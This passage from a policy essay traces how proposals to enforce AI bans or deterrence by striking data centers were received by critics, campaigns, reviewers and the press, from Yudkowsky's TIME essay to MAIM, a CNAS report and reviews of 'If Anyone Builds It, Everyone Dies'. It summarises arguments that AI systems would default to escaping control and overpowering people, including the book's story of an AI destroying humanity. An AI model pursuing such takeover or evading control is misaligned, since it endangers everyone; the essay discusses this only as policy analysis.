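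The airstrike line does not appear in Roytburg's account of these claims or in the replies. It is also absent from *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026), which reports on Sacks's appearance at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. There Sacks called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" and warned that 1,200 state AI laws could make the United States lose its lead over China. He gave Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt data center construction as one example of pessimism.

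The line would fit poorly with Sacks's account of a hidden campaign disguised as public opinion, because Yudkowsky published his most alarming proposal in a national magazine under his own name.

### The 2026 campaigns

Andreessen Horowitz and its allies founded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, for the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network launched in August 2025 with $100 million, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one of its stated goals was to counter "doomer" calls. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics (Gage, 2026).

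Its first target, NOTUS reported, was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risks and plans for reducing them. An opponent might try to connect a modest reporting rule like this one with the TIME essay.

The early ads did not use the airstrike line. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) describes the first two. The first attacked the RAISE Act. The second, six weeks later, attacked Bores for his earlier job at the data company Palantir, saying he had made money "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration agency. Andreessen had used the airstrike line himself in 2023, but the network he funded evidently thought Manhattan Democrats would care more about immigration enforcement.

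The network also used the argument from association. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, said Bores was "bought and sold" by Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruist community. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that industry super PACs were calling AI safety advocates "doomers" and accusing them of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. The article confirmed that the company's early investors included Moskovitz and Tallinn. The accusation of favoring Anthropic is hard to combine with the airstrike line, since the ban in the TIME essay would stop Anthropic too.

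*Consider Supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Bores's opponents also mailed glossy leaflets about "doomers" to voters who had never heard the word. It alleges that Leading the Future helped to run a Twitter account called "Jonathan Doomer", which posed as a violent AI safety extremist. If true, this would be a cruder way to give the same impression that the shorthand can give, that people who worry about AI want to attack somebody. But the author was openly campaigning for Bores, and the post includes evidence of what the account wrote but not of who ran it. The post also claims that the network's ads avoided AI safety, although the first was about the RAISE Act.

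Bores lost the primary in June 2026, but his defeat wasn't a clear win for opponents of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future began attacking him.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Most of the Republicans they supported lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Gage counts $27.9 million spent by the industry's side and $44.4 million by super PACs that favor AI safety or oppose the AI companies on populist grounds, so Sacks was right, at least by then, that his opponents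 had money. Voters also sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, so by the end of 2026 a candidate could oppose new data centers without seeming like an extremist.

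## How similar proposals from national-security writers were received

In March 2025 and again in August 2026, writers with closer ties to the defense world than Yudkowsky also discussed attacking data centers, but for different reasons. Their reception is a rough test of what critics of his TIME essay objected to. If the critics found an attack on a data center outrageous whoever suggested it, these writers should have met the same ridicule. They should have had an easier time if the objection was to Yudkowsky himself or to his belief that AI will kill everyone.

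### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes its model from the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks is an AI researcher who appears on Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' list of extreme rhetoric. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country gets close to superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. If the country lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it might learn to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles, and could then dictate terms. The rivals can't accept either outcome, and a government that understands this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, echoing mutual assured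 destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without bringing about its own ruin.

They expect the sabotage to escalate in stages, though they think "kinetic attacks", meaning physical ones, are "likely unnecessary". Spies first find out what a rival is building. Insiders or hackers then secretly disrupt the training run, much as Stuxnet was meant to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment. If that fails, a state may openly hack the data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The last two stages are a physical attack on the data center and a wider conflict.

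In an appendix, "Superintelligence Strategy" says it is not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. It says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, just as analysts of mutual assured destruction were not calling for nuclear war. This is about half right, because the paper also advises governments to develop more cyberattacks against AI projects, make their readiness to "maim" such projects common knowledge, and spell out an escalation ladder that includes possible physical strikes. It favors an agreement between governments not to fortify data centers, since a data center that nobody can hit would undermine deterrence. A government that took this advice would be announcing in advance that it might bomb a data center, which is what Yudkowsky wanted governments to do.

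| | The TIME essay, 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who strikes | States that have agreed on a ban | Any rival power, alone if necessary |
| When | A country outside the agreement is building a large GPU cluster | A rival decides that a project is an unacceptable risk and milder sabotage has failed |
| Legal basis | A treaty, applied even to countries that never signed it | No treaty; each state looks after its own survival |
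| Purpose | To keep a worldwide ban in force indefinitely | To stop any country from dominating the others or losing control, until countries can develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision |

The 2025 scheme, MAIM, is in one respect more alarming than Yudkowsky's. The airstrike he described could come only after the great powers had shut down their own largest clusters. Under MAIM, a country can expect to lose its project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", even if that rival is training a similar system. But MAIM puts several milder steps before a physical attack, while the essay has none between tracking chips and an airstrike.

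"Superintelligence Strategy" is also closer to Yudkowsky's view of the danger than its tone suggests. It rejects the "doomer" outlook, which it defines as the conviction that calamity is a foregone conclusion, but it says that if people let AI systems take over AI research at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". It dismisses a voluntary moratorium on the grounds that governments will break any treaty not backed by "the threat of force". Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion two years earlier, which led him to write the sentence about airstrikes.

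The paper gives little sign of this. Its bibliography omits the TIME essay but cites a 2022 conversation in which Yudkowsky discussed an act like "melting all GPUs", in which somebody, possibly not a government, would use advanced AI to stop everyone else from building a superintelligence. The paper contrasts its approach with that one, and the two do differ, but that is the Yudkowsky proposal least like the paper's own.

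### How specialists responded

Specialists treated MAIM as strategy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three claims leading to two conclusions, then reviews the grounds for it. It describes the violent part as "kinetic strikes on compute and energy infrastructure", which is much milder wording than "bomb the data centers" even though it adds the power supply as a target.

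*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the risks of an AI race, counts deterrence among its "promising strategies" but questions whether sabotage could stop AI for good. Its first objection is that deterrence risks military escalation. It also argues that if companies get very good at protecting their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, a rival loses the lower rungs of the ladder and can threaten only missiles, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable". Vice had made a cruder version of this objection to Yudkowsky when it imagined bombs falling on San Antonio.

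On an online forum, one reader thought the comparison with nuclear deterrence was tenuous, because defenders would learn to block each new cyberattack. Another questioned the assumption that the attacks would stay in cyberspace, arguing that the Chinese government might go beyond covert sabotage if it believed an American superintelligence would defeat it permanently.

These responses give a slightly too favorable impression of the 2025 paper, because anyone who reads a long document on deterrence is already inclined to discuss the subject. The TIME essay had such readers too, including the effective altruists who tried to work out whether a strike was worth the risk of war. But the paper did not appear in a mass-market magazine, so it had fewer chances to attract readers without that inclination.

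People had already discussed sabotage in 2023, when the idea had none of this respectability. In a forum discussion of the TIME essay, someone asked whether Yudkowsky's supporters would bomb an American data center if China and Russia had accepted the ban and the United States had not. One participant said yes, if diplomacy had failed, and also wished that all countries would sabotage one another's AI projects, so that the Earth might "uncoordinate" its way out of building AI even if it couldn't coordinate. That proposal is close to MAIM, but it lacks MAIM's escalation ladder.

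### Whether a different essay would have done better

A forum exchange about the deterrence paper turned into an argument over the TIME essay. A participant from the Washington policy world praised the paper for including missile strikes and was puzzled that people in AI policy avoided the subject. American officials had already said they might answer some cyberattacks with physical force. The participant wrote that in Washington, the gaffe would be to call something a major national security threat and then rule out military action against it.

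Another participant blamed the reaction to Yudkowsky. People had tried to convince this participant that Yudkowsky's mention of force was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, repeatedly citing Twitter threads in which opponents made fun of it. Others in the field apparently concluded that they would get the same treatment and kept quiet. If so, besides misinforming the public about one essay, the shorthand discouraged people who took enforcement seriously from talking about it.

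A third participant thought Yudkowsky could have done better with security readers. "If you zoom out several layers of abstraction", this commenter wrote, the airstrike is not very different from the paper's escalation ladder. But the essay has no ladder, and it doesn't explain how governments would reach an agreement or track all the chips, or how confident they could be of catching a cheater. Few officials have the time or inclination to judge an argument from first principles, so they look for concrete evidence or experts they trust. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky was far too certain of doom, and that a 20 or even 50 percent chance of it would call for a very different strategy.

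The criticism that Yudkowsky gave too little detail is mostly fair. He called for international agreements and for tracking every GPU, but didn't say how to do either. Hendrycks and colleagues describe export licenses that follow each chip through every resale, chips that calculate their location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country, and cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with the chips. An official can give a list like that to a staff member to work on. The detail also makes the author look like someone who has considered the consequences of being wrong.

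A ladder might not have protected Yudkowsky from ridicule. An accelerationist looking for a line to quote would have skipped the lower rungs, as several writers skipped the treaty. A version for security readers would also probably have dropped the passages about children and everyone on Earth dying, which were why many of TIME's readers took notice. The same commenter had worried in 2023 that the essay would make all of AI safety look bad, but no longer thought so. By 2025, enough different people were worried about AI that each could say "I'm not like those folks" and make a separate case.

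### Strikes on China

Jacob Stokes's credentials were as likely as anyone's to protect him from criticism. He had worked on national security in the Obama administration and is second in charge of Indo-Pacific security research at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *Jacob Stokes*. His report, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), appeared on August 27. It assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how AGI would change the rivalry between the United States and China.

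The public summary recommends "a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from developing AGI, but does not mention bombs. The full report includes the sentence "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions," quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Stokes considers strikes on the sites that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive ones before the system exists. He also calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. At an online event the following week, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would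 need to justify such measures.

Stokes's reason for a strike differs from Yudkowsky's. His report lists loss of control among the ways AGI could affect the U.S.-China rivalry, but the strike he discusses would keep China from reaching AGI first, while the United States would keep building its own AI. Yudkowsky had insisted that China must be able to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

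The press treated Stokes much as it had treated Yudkowsky in 2023. The German technology site WinFuture published *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), whose headline translates as "Crazy proposal: USA should bomb China's AGI data centers". "Should bomb" repeats a familiar error, since Stokes wanted officials to study the option and prepare for it. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, also turned an option into a proposal. One reader looked for the quotations, probably only in the summary, could not find them, and accused the journalists of propaganda.

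Futurism offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison because it covered both Yudkowsky's TIME essay and Stokes's proposal. In 2023 the site reduced Yudkowsky's plan to shutting AI down "by any means necessary". In 2026 it published Wilkins's article, which said Stokes had "a brilliant idea to flatten the competition: simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". If anything, the site treated Stokes more harshly, despite his government experience. Wilkins also reminded readers that Yudkowsky had suggested bombing before Stokes did, a connection that Hendrycks and colleagues had avoided.

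More serious critics focused on the risk of war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said that hitting Chinese data centers because of how somebody might use them later would be "the height of recklessness". The Chinese-language site 华侨网 quoted him in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) and objected that Stokes was using a technology that does not exist yet to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. Both objections apply equally to the airstrike sentence.

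### Why the receptions differed

Stokes's credentials did not keep critics from using the word "crazy", and "Former Obama Admin Official" was part of what made his report a story. His credentials may have affected what people said about his character. Critics treated him as a reckless hawk, a familiar type in Washington, and argued with his judgment, whereas Andreessen had treated Yudkowsky's proposal as a symptom of a cult. Stokes still faced guilt by association. 华侨网 went on from him to American politicians and think-tank figures it described as threatening military strikes at every turn.

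Wording probably matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote "kinetic attacks", placed them fourth on a list of five and called them unlikely to be needed, which is hard to turn into a good headline. Stokes wrote "bombed", and Futurism put the sentence directly under its headline. Yudkowsky, who admired Orwell's attack on euphemism, had also chosen a plain word and was attacked for it. Stokes also named China, which Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence did not, so wording can't explain all of the difference between how Stokes and the 2025 paper were received.

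Who has a motive to object depends partly on whether a proposal calls for deterrence or prohibition. A worldwide ban would close the companies that Andreessen invests in. MAIM would leave them open, and the 2025 paper also calls for more American chip factories and drones. The paper dismisses accelerationists' hands-off approach as neither credible nor coherent, but it threatens their business far less than a ban would. Stokes's scenario threatens only Chinese companies. That may be why the technology press and China's defenders mocked his report, while venture capitalists had led the attack on Yudkowsky.

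Opinion about AI had moved by 2025, and later events made data centers look like ordinary targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, discusses AI infrastructure as key terrain that armies will have to defend. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the RAND Corporation, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson from the Cold War than MAIM does. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to stay vulnerable.

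This helps explain why specialists could discuss the subject calmly, but it doesn't explain the headlines. Stokes wrote last, when the idea should have been least shocking, and still got a rougher reception than the 2025 paper. To non-specialists, a plain statement that one country might bomb another's data centers still sounded mad in 2026, whoever made it. Yudkowsky's critics were reacting partly to the act itself, and would have found something to mock even if a general had written the essay.

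## Reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which again calls for a worldwide ban that governments would enforce with airstrikes if necessary. The book explains the plan at greater length and in more careful wording than the TIME essay did. Critics also had less excuse for judging the plan by one sentence, since they had 233 pages to read. Most of those who mentioned the strikes included enough context for readers to see who would bomb what, and a few asked whether the book had justified such a drastic policy.

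### What the book proposes

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way companies make modern AI. Engineers grow a system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line. Nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers or reliably choose what its goals will be. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence grown this way would have strange goals and little use for people, and would win any conflict with them.

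Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they want to stop now with an analogy, which Transformer's *Book Review* quotes. In it, AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, starting at $10 billion, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Every company has a reason to climb one more rung, but if they all keep climbing without knowing where the top is, everyone eventually dies.

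The plan begins with an international authority that would monitor any cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Collier points out in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that companies use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model. The limit is therefore more than a thousand times smaller than a frontier cluster. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to make it illegal to keep "publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques". Without that rule, the limit would become less effective every year, because people could train a dangerous system with fewer and fewer chips.

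Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes the passage on enforcement. An international coalition would destroy a rogue data center through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war, because "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". According to Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, governments would first threaten to intervene and would use force only "if softer persuasion fails".

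The coalition would also have to find the data center. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is easier than it sounds in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. A site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and the building and its power lines are visible to satellites. A government could hide the site inside a mountain, as the United States did with its Cheyenne Mountain command center. The diesel generators there could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips, but they would burn about one tank truck of fuel a day. A secret site with 200,000 chips would need 20 trucks a day, and spies would notice the traffic.

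This argument works for giant sites but not for clusters near the book's limit of eight chips. The supplement estimates that one AI chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so nine chips would use about as much as nine homes, and no satellite would find them. Inspectors would have to depend on sales records and informers. Exceeding the limit triggers monitoring, not an attack, so a coalition would need a second, much higher threshold for using force, and it would have to defend that threshold to the country it was about to attack.

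### How the book differs from the essay

The book's enforcement passage fixes several faults of the airstrike sentence in Yudkowsky's 2023 essay. The essay named only an airstrike, while the book also lists cyberattacks and sabotage, either of which might stop a training run without killing the people in the building. The word "conventional" rules out the nuclear misreading that he had spent the days after the essay correcting. The comparison with nuclear weapons is next to the threat, so a critic who quotes the passage is likely to quote the reason for it too. Unlike the essay, the book also warns readers in a two-sentence footnote not to turn to violence themselves "even if you feel desperate".

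In other ways the book goes further than the essay. The essay's policy passage, which *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* reproduces, accounted for better algorithms by lowering the ceiling on computing power over time. The book proposes trying to keep people from discovering and sharing those algorithms, which means restricting what scientists may publish.

Like the essay, the draft treaty that accompanies the book covers countries that never sign it, the feature that critics of the essay's legality found most troubling. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes the draft, which requires members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures by other Parties to dissuade and prevent" the development of superintelligence in those countries. These measures could include an airstrike, though the wording does not make that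 obvious. Diplomats have good reason to write this way, since a treaty also has to cover sanctions and warnings. But the phrase is the kind of euphemism Yudkowsky dislikes, and it is unlikely to become a slogan.

Yudkowsky's later summary in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is even milder. It proposes that governments gather the expensive specialized chips in a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision.

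### How reviewers reported the strikes

Eight of the eleven reviews compared here mentioned strikes or military force. Six of those described the threat in the book, and the other two relied on Yudkowsky's earlier statements. The sample is neither exhaustive nor random, so the proportion can't be generalized to all reviews. For example, it leaves out The New York Times, whose reviewer wrote that the book "reads like a Scientology manual", according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*

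| Review | Strikes or force | Treaty and warnings | Basis | What the point is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | "the threat of bombing data centers" | Treaty and threat | The book | To weigh the policy |
| UnHerd | Bombing the data centers of a country that breaks the treaty | Treaty | The book | To weigh the policy |
| Mindplex | Military intervention | Treaty, with persuasion first | The book | To describe the policy |
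| Reason | Cyberattacks, sabotage, airstrikes | International coalition | The book | To condemn the policy before disputing the premise |
| Review reposted on a forum | Bombing "unregistered data centres" | International monitoring | The book | To dismiss the book |
| Ball | Military strikes on "any country" doing AI research | Public warning, no treaty | The book | To dismiss the book |
| Watkins | "no talk of nuclear strikes" | Neither | Earlier statements | To dismiss the book |
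| McLauchlan | Air strikes on "rogue data centres" | Moratorium | A misidentified op-ed | To explain his enemies |
| Collier | None | Chip monitoring | n/a | n/a |
| The Argument | None | Ban enforced like nuclear treaties | n/a | n/a |
| Kraus | None | Treaty and chip monitoring | n/a | n/a |

None of these reviews reduced the plan to "bomb the data centers". The plainest version is in UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025), which says that Yudkowsky and Soares want an enforceable global agreement, and that if a country broke it, "its data centers should be bombed". This is fair because it includes the condition for the bombing. It even makes the plan sound slightly milder than it is, since "broke it" suggests a country that had signed the treaty, and the draft treaty also covers countries that refused to sign.

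One hostile review, which a user reposted on a forum, also describes the book's plan roughly correctly. The reviewer calls the policies "basically nonsense" but reports that the targets would be unregistered data centers and that an international body would do the registering. They also complain that the book hardly mentions climate change, which in their view threatens billions of people now.

*The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), a review for The Spectator, strays furthest from the book. Ball writes that nuclear powers would track all AI research and "strike militarily any country engaging in such practices". Taken literally, this would require attacks on almost every country with a computer science department, including the nuclear powers themselves. Ball omits the ban, and he makes the target a country instead of a building, as some accounts of the essay did.

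Ball's objection to the plan is better than his summary of it. He doubts that the superpowers would trust one another to keep their commitments, and remarks that China "would presumably not object" if the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that China would have joined the ban and agreed to its enforcement in advance. But China is North Korea's treaty ally, and it might not keep that promise once it saw American missiles near its border. Ball thinks the plan could easily start a thermonuclear war.

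Ball also faults Yudkowsky and Soares for making "huge, confident recommendations" after admitting that they are outside their expertise. The book's online supplement does describe its proposals as first drafts that nobody should treat as confident or authoritative. But Ball is partly right, because that caveat applies to how to inspect chips, not to whether to shut down AI development.

The two reviewers who relied on Yudkowsky's earlier statements both got them wrong. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, argues that the book makes Yudkowsky look saner by leaving out his worst opinions. His example is that there is "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". The TIME essay had not proposed nuclear strikes either, though Yudkowsky had described them in a podcast remark he later retracted. Watkins also overlooks the book's passage on conventional strikes and nuclear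 risk, which counts against his claim that the book hides Yudkowsky's extremism.

In *Book of the Day*, a review in the New Zealand Listener, McLauchlan (2025) reports that Yudkowsky defended air strikes on rogue data centers "in a recent New York Times op-ed". This is almost certainly the TIME essay, which was by then two and a half years old. McLauchlan mentions it to explain why AI companies dislike Yudkowsky, citing a half-remembered article when he could have quoted the book under review. The mistake does little harm, but it shows how detached the line had become from its source.

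### The reviews that left the strikes out

Collier's review, The Argument's review and Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) do not mention strikes. All three reviewers know the field well. Collier worries about superintelligent AI too, the reviewer for The Argument had been debating Yudkowsky for years, and Kraus used to write a newsletter on AI policy. They may have thought the danger mattered more than the enforcement. The Argument's reviewer wrote that the only question worth asking about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. Some people in the field may also have learned to avoid the subject after the ridicule of 2023, though nothing in the three reviews shows this.

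Leaving out the strikes can also mislead readers. The Argument says that Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban "enforced like nuclear nonproliferation treaties", which is true but makes most people think of inspections. Somebody who read only that sentence would be surprised to learn that the plan includes bombing a country that may have nuclear weapons. This omission is less damaging than leaving out the treaty, as "bomb the data centers" does, because it doesn't falsely accuse anyone of proposing a crime. But a voter deciding whether to support the ban would want to know about both the treaty and the strikes.

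Readers in an online discussion of the book pointed out a problem with the comparison to nuclear treaties. The great powers agreed to limit their nuclear weapons only after building them, and they kept enough to destroy the world. Under the book's proposal, they would give up superintelligence before anyone had it. One reader predicted that the United States and China would both sign a ban and both build hidden clusters. Another replied that a working cluster is harder to hide than a warhead because it needs electricity.

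### "Casual authoritarianism"

Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted the enforcement passage accurately and called the program "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The reviewer seems to have been most offended by the book's assurance that these measures "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives". The reviewer thought a complete ban on research into a useful technology, enforced by militarized international bodies, would put the world on a "permanent wartime footing".

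On chips, the assurance is plausible for most people. NVIDIA's H100, one of the most common AI chips in 2025, cost about $30,000, and companies run it in data centers. Someone who helped write the book's supplement conceded in a forum discussion that the treaty would probably also cover some powerful desktop machines sold for AI work. Covering those machines would annoy hobbyists, but it would be far from tyrannical.

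The research ban is harder to dismiss. The supplement estimates that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve AI algorithms, but acknowledges that a cautious count could be far higher, since there are tens of millions of software engineers. Its main precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed to suspend certain experiments with DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI researchers would need laws, which might require a government license to publish. Letting a government decide which mathematics people may share would increase its power, whatever the book says about state power.

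The phrase "wartime footing" is an exaggeration. Governments have policed nuclear technology for decades, and have bombed a few sites, without most people feeling that they live in a war. An AI ban might need more force because many more people would profit from breaking it.

### A drastic remedy and a thin argument

Transformer, which covers AI policy, made the best objection to the book's enforcement plan. It agrees that companies must at some point stop building more capable AI, and its reviewer found the demand for a shutdown "completely understandable" given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Stopping at once could be sensible if there may be no warning before the fatal training run. But the reviewer thought the book didn't spend "nearly enough time" on why governments should choose the measures it calls for, which are chip monitoring, a publishing ban and the threat of bombing, or why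 weaker ones would fail.

This is a fair demand to make of anyone who wants to risk a war. One of the magazine's readers replied that nobody can cover everything in 233 pages and that the online resources go into much more detail. They do, and a reader whose review is also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* found the online supplement to chapter 13 more direct than the chapter. But most people who buy a book never read its website, and the supplement's page on shutting down AI development explains how to find data centers but doesn't discuss whether to bomb them.

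*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* separates three claims that a government would have to accept to act on the book. The book argues at length for the first, that building superintelligence with current techniques causes catastrophe. The other two are that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that the treaty must come now. The book defends these two "far less fully", according to the paper.

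Some arithmetic shows why the extra claims matter. Suppose an official gives each of the three an 80 percent chance of being true and treats them as independent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

Someone who is fairly sure of every step should then be only about half sure of the conclusion. That may be plenty of confidence for signing a treaty, but it is a much weaker justification for bombing a country that didn't sign.

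Collier argues that the chip limits "aren't neatly separable" from Yudkowsky and Soares's beliefs about how superintelligence will arrive. They expect a single system to improve itself so quickly that nobody can monitor it or use other AI systems against it. If progress is more gradual, people get more than one try, and less extreme policies might work. Collier says Yudkowsky and Soares give this fast takeoff two sentences in the book's introduction and barely defend it. Yudkowsky told her that his case doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. She disagreed, because without a sudden jump she couldn't see why every attempt to make AI safe had to fail.

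Transformer's reviewer also criticized the presentation, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares had described their policies "in the most shocking way possible" and should have pointed out that military force implicitly backs every international agreement. That last claim is too strong, since countries don't enforce postal treaties by invasion. Following the advice might have spared Yudkowsky and Soares some headlines, but it would also have hidden the proposed airstrikes behind a general remark about treaties. A critic who found them there would have had a better story than one about an author proposing them openly.

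### Contesting the premise

The standard reply is that the remedy follows if the premise is true, so critics should argue about the premise. UnHerd's reviewer makes this point most clearly, writing that a treaty-breaker's data centers would be bombed and that "if you accept the premise, that's not an overreaction either". A few months earlier, President Trump had ordered the bombing of Iranian nuclear facilities because Iran might have been close to building a bomb. If AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, as Elon Musk has said, it seems odd to find the same response unthinkable.

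This answers the reviews that treat the mention of airstrikes as a refutation. A proposal can be horrifying and correct, and whether AI will kill everyone doesn't depend on whether Yudkowsky would bomb a data center to prevent it. But Iran is an easier case than the ones that worry Ball, because it had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

UnHerd's reviewer doubts that doom is as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares think. The review cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone below 25 percent, and two self-described optimists who put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1 percent. The reviewer calls a 25 percent risk at least a thousand times too high, which implies accepting no more than about one chance in 4,000. A 25 percent risk is a good reason to stop the companies, but it doesn't settle whether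 to bomb a holdout, since the strike could start a war.

An analogy in The Argument has the same limit. In it, someone who thinks a plane has a 50-50 chance of crashing should ground it first and call in the engineers afterward. Grounding a plane costs little and hurts nobody, so the analogy supports a moratorium, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about a foreign airline that refuses to ground its planes. The reviewer was still unsure whether anyone could give AI safe goals, but called for working with other countries to ban building superintelligence. That is much of the book's policy, reached from weaker premises and without taking a position on force.

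Even accepting the full premise doesn't lead specifically to this remedy. A critic on another forum complained that the treaty was far too weak for the danger the book describes. If everyone is really about to die, the critic wrote, governments should consider creating a world government, or sending everybody who knows how to build AI to a technology-free monastery and hunting down those who refuse. The critic meant to show that a treaty can't do what the book asks of it. The suggestion also undermines the argument that the remedy follows from the premise, since the monastery follows about as well as the airstrike.

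Several reviewers did contest the premise. Reason argued that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it, and so assume that any intelligent system will try to take control. The reviewer pointed out that Google Maps can predict a commute but can't drive the car. The reviewer also claimed that the parts of an AI agent that plan and act are ordinary, readable software wrapped around a language model. This claim is now outdated, because companies train the models themselves to plan and act.

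Kraus asks how difficult it is to give AI safe goals, whether a hostile system would actually win, and what will happen before anyone builds one. In the book's story of an AI called Sable that destroys humanity, the company does no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of starting a plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world that has already lived through years of disruptive AI. People alarmed by earlier systems might pass laws, and researchers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review by an AI safety researcher, disagrees with the book's policy mainly because of what could happen before superintelligence. The researcher expects many chances to reduce the risk during that period and would put most of the effort into them. If Kraus and the researcher are right, the case for threatening airstrikes is much weaker, although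 Kraus adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### What readers might remember

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, worried about what the public would take away from the book. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said he had asked GPT-5 Pro to summarize the book's argument, and then what readers would think it was about. The first summary described governments "neutralizing rogue datacenters" if necessary, while the second described them as "prepared to sabotage or bomb rogue datacenters". The second summary is a language model's guess rather than a survey of readers, but it changes the verb in the same way that human writers had in 2023.

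MacAskill puts the existential risk from AI between 1 and 10 percent and favors trying many modest measures at once. He feared that readers who saw a decades-long ban as the only hope would give up on easier measures. He also described a conversation with someone who took the risk seriously and was rich enough to double the money going to AI safety. This person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that a dumb idea and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that the TIME essay had a lot to do with this reaction. If so, the essay cost the field a great deal of money. In MacAskill's account, though, the person objected to stopping AI development, not to bombing data centers.

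## Blame after the April 2026 attacks on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. A White House adviser and an OpenAI executive soon blamed people who warn that AI may cause human extinction, citing the outlook of "the Doomers" and the title of the book Yudkowsky and Soares had published seven months earlier. The airstrike sentence, which critics had used for three years to link AI safety with violence, played a smaller part in this argument than one might expect.

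### The attacks and the criminal cases

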